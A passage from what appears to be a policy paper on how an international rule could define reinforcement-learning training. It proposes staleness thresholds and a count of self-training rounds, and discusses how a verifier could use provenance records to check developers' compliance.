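| 4,096 | 32 | 31 | 188 |
| 256,000 (expert iteration) | 2,000 | 1,999 | 3 |
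| 768,000 from an unrelated model | 6,000 | Not defined | 0 |

Nothing in this sequence marks where reinforcement learning ends, so the rule has to state a threshold. Without one, a developer close to the limit could generate answers in larger rounds and report the training as supervised.

A staleness threshold is easy to state, but developers could easily avoid it. If a rule counted only data less than 50 updates old, a developer could train at a staleness of 64, where Hu, Zhou and colleagues found final accuracy similar to that at 8. Counting data from any earlier version of the model would prevent this, but it would also cover a single round of filtered answers, which some regulators might want to allow.

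The rule could instead count how many times the model has learned from its own output. Give the starting weights a count of zero, and after each update set

count(new version) = max(count(old version), 1 + count(behaviour policy)).

Over 6,000 updates, the count reaches 6,000 in lockstep, 1,200 with a fixed lag of 4, and 93 with a fixed lag of 64. Three rounds of expert iteration give a count of 3. Because the formula takes the maximum, one fresh rollout per batch would raise the count as much as a full batch of them, so the rule should also set a minimum share of the data. A developer could lower the count by using fewer, larger rounds, but the model would then have fewer chances to learn from its latest attempts.

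Choosing the threshold is a policy decision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that verifying a technical limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the original concern. Justifying a threshold of ten rounds would require evidence that the risk at issue grows with repeated rounds.

A verifier can apply any of these definitions with one provenance record. The record is enough to calculate the staleness, the number of rounds and the share of the model's own data, and to recalculate them if the threshold changes. Large lies about a rollout's age are easier to catch than small ones, because versions thousands of updates apart should differ much more than neighbouring ones. A false label of 51 on a rollout that is 49 updates old would be hard to detect, so the threshold should fall where honest runs have little data.

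The record is least useful when a developer declares its own model's answers as a supplier's dataset, because the entry doesn't include a policy version. The verifier could check whether any saved version of the model assigns unusually high probabilities to a sample of that dataset. A match would justify asking the supplier for records, but it wouldn't prove the source, since a model also assigns high probabilities to text it has memorised.
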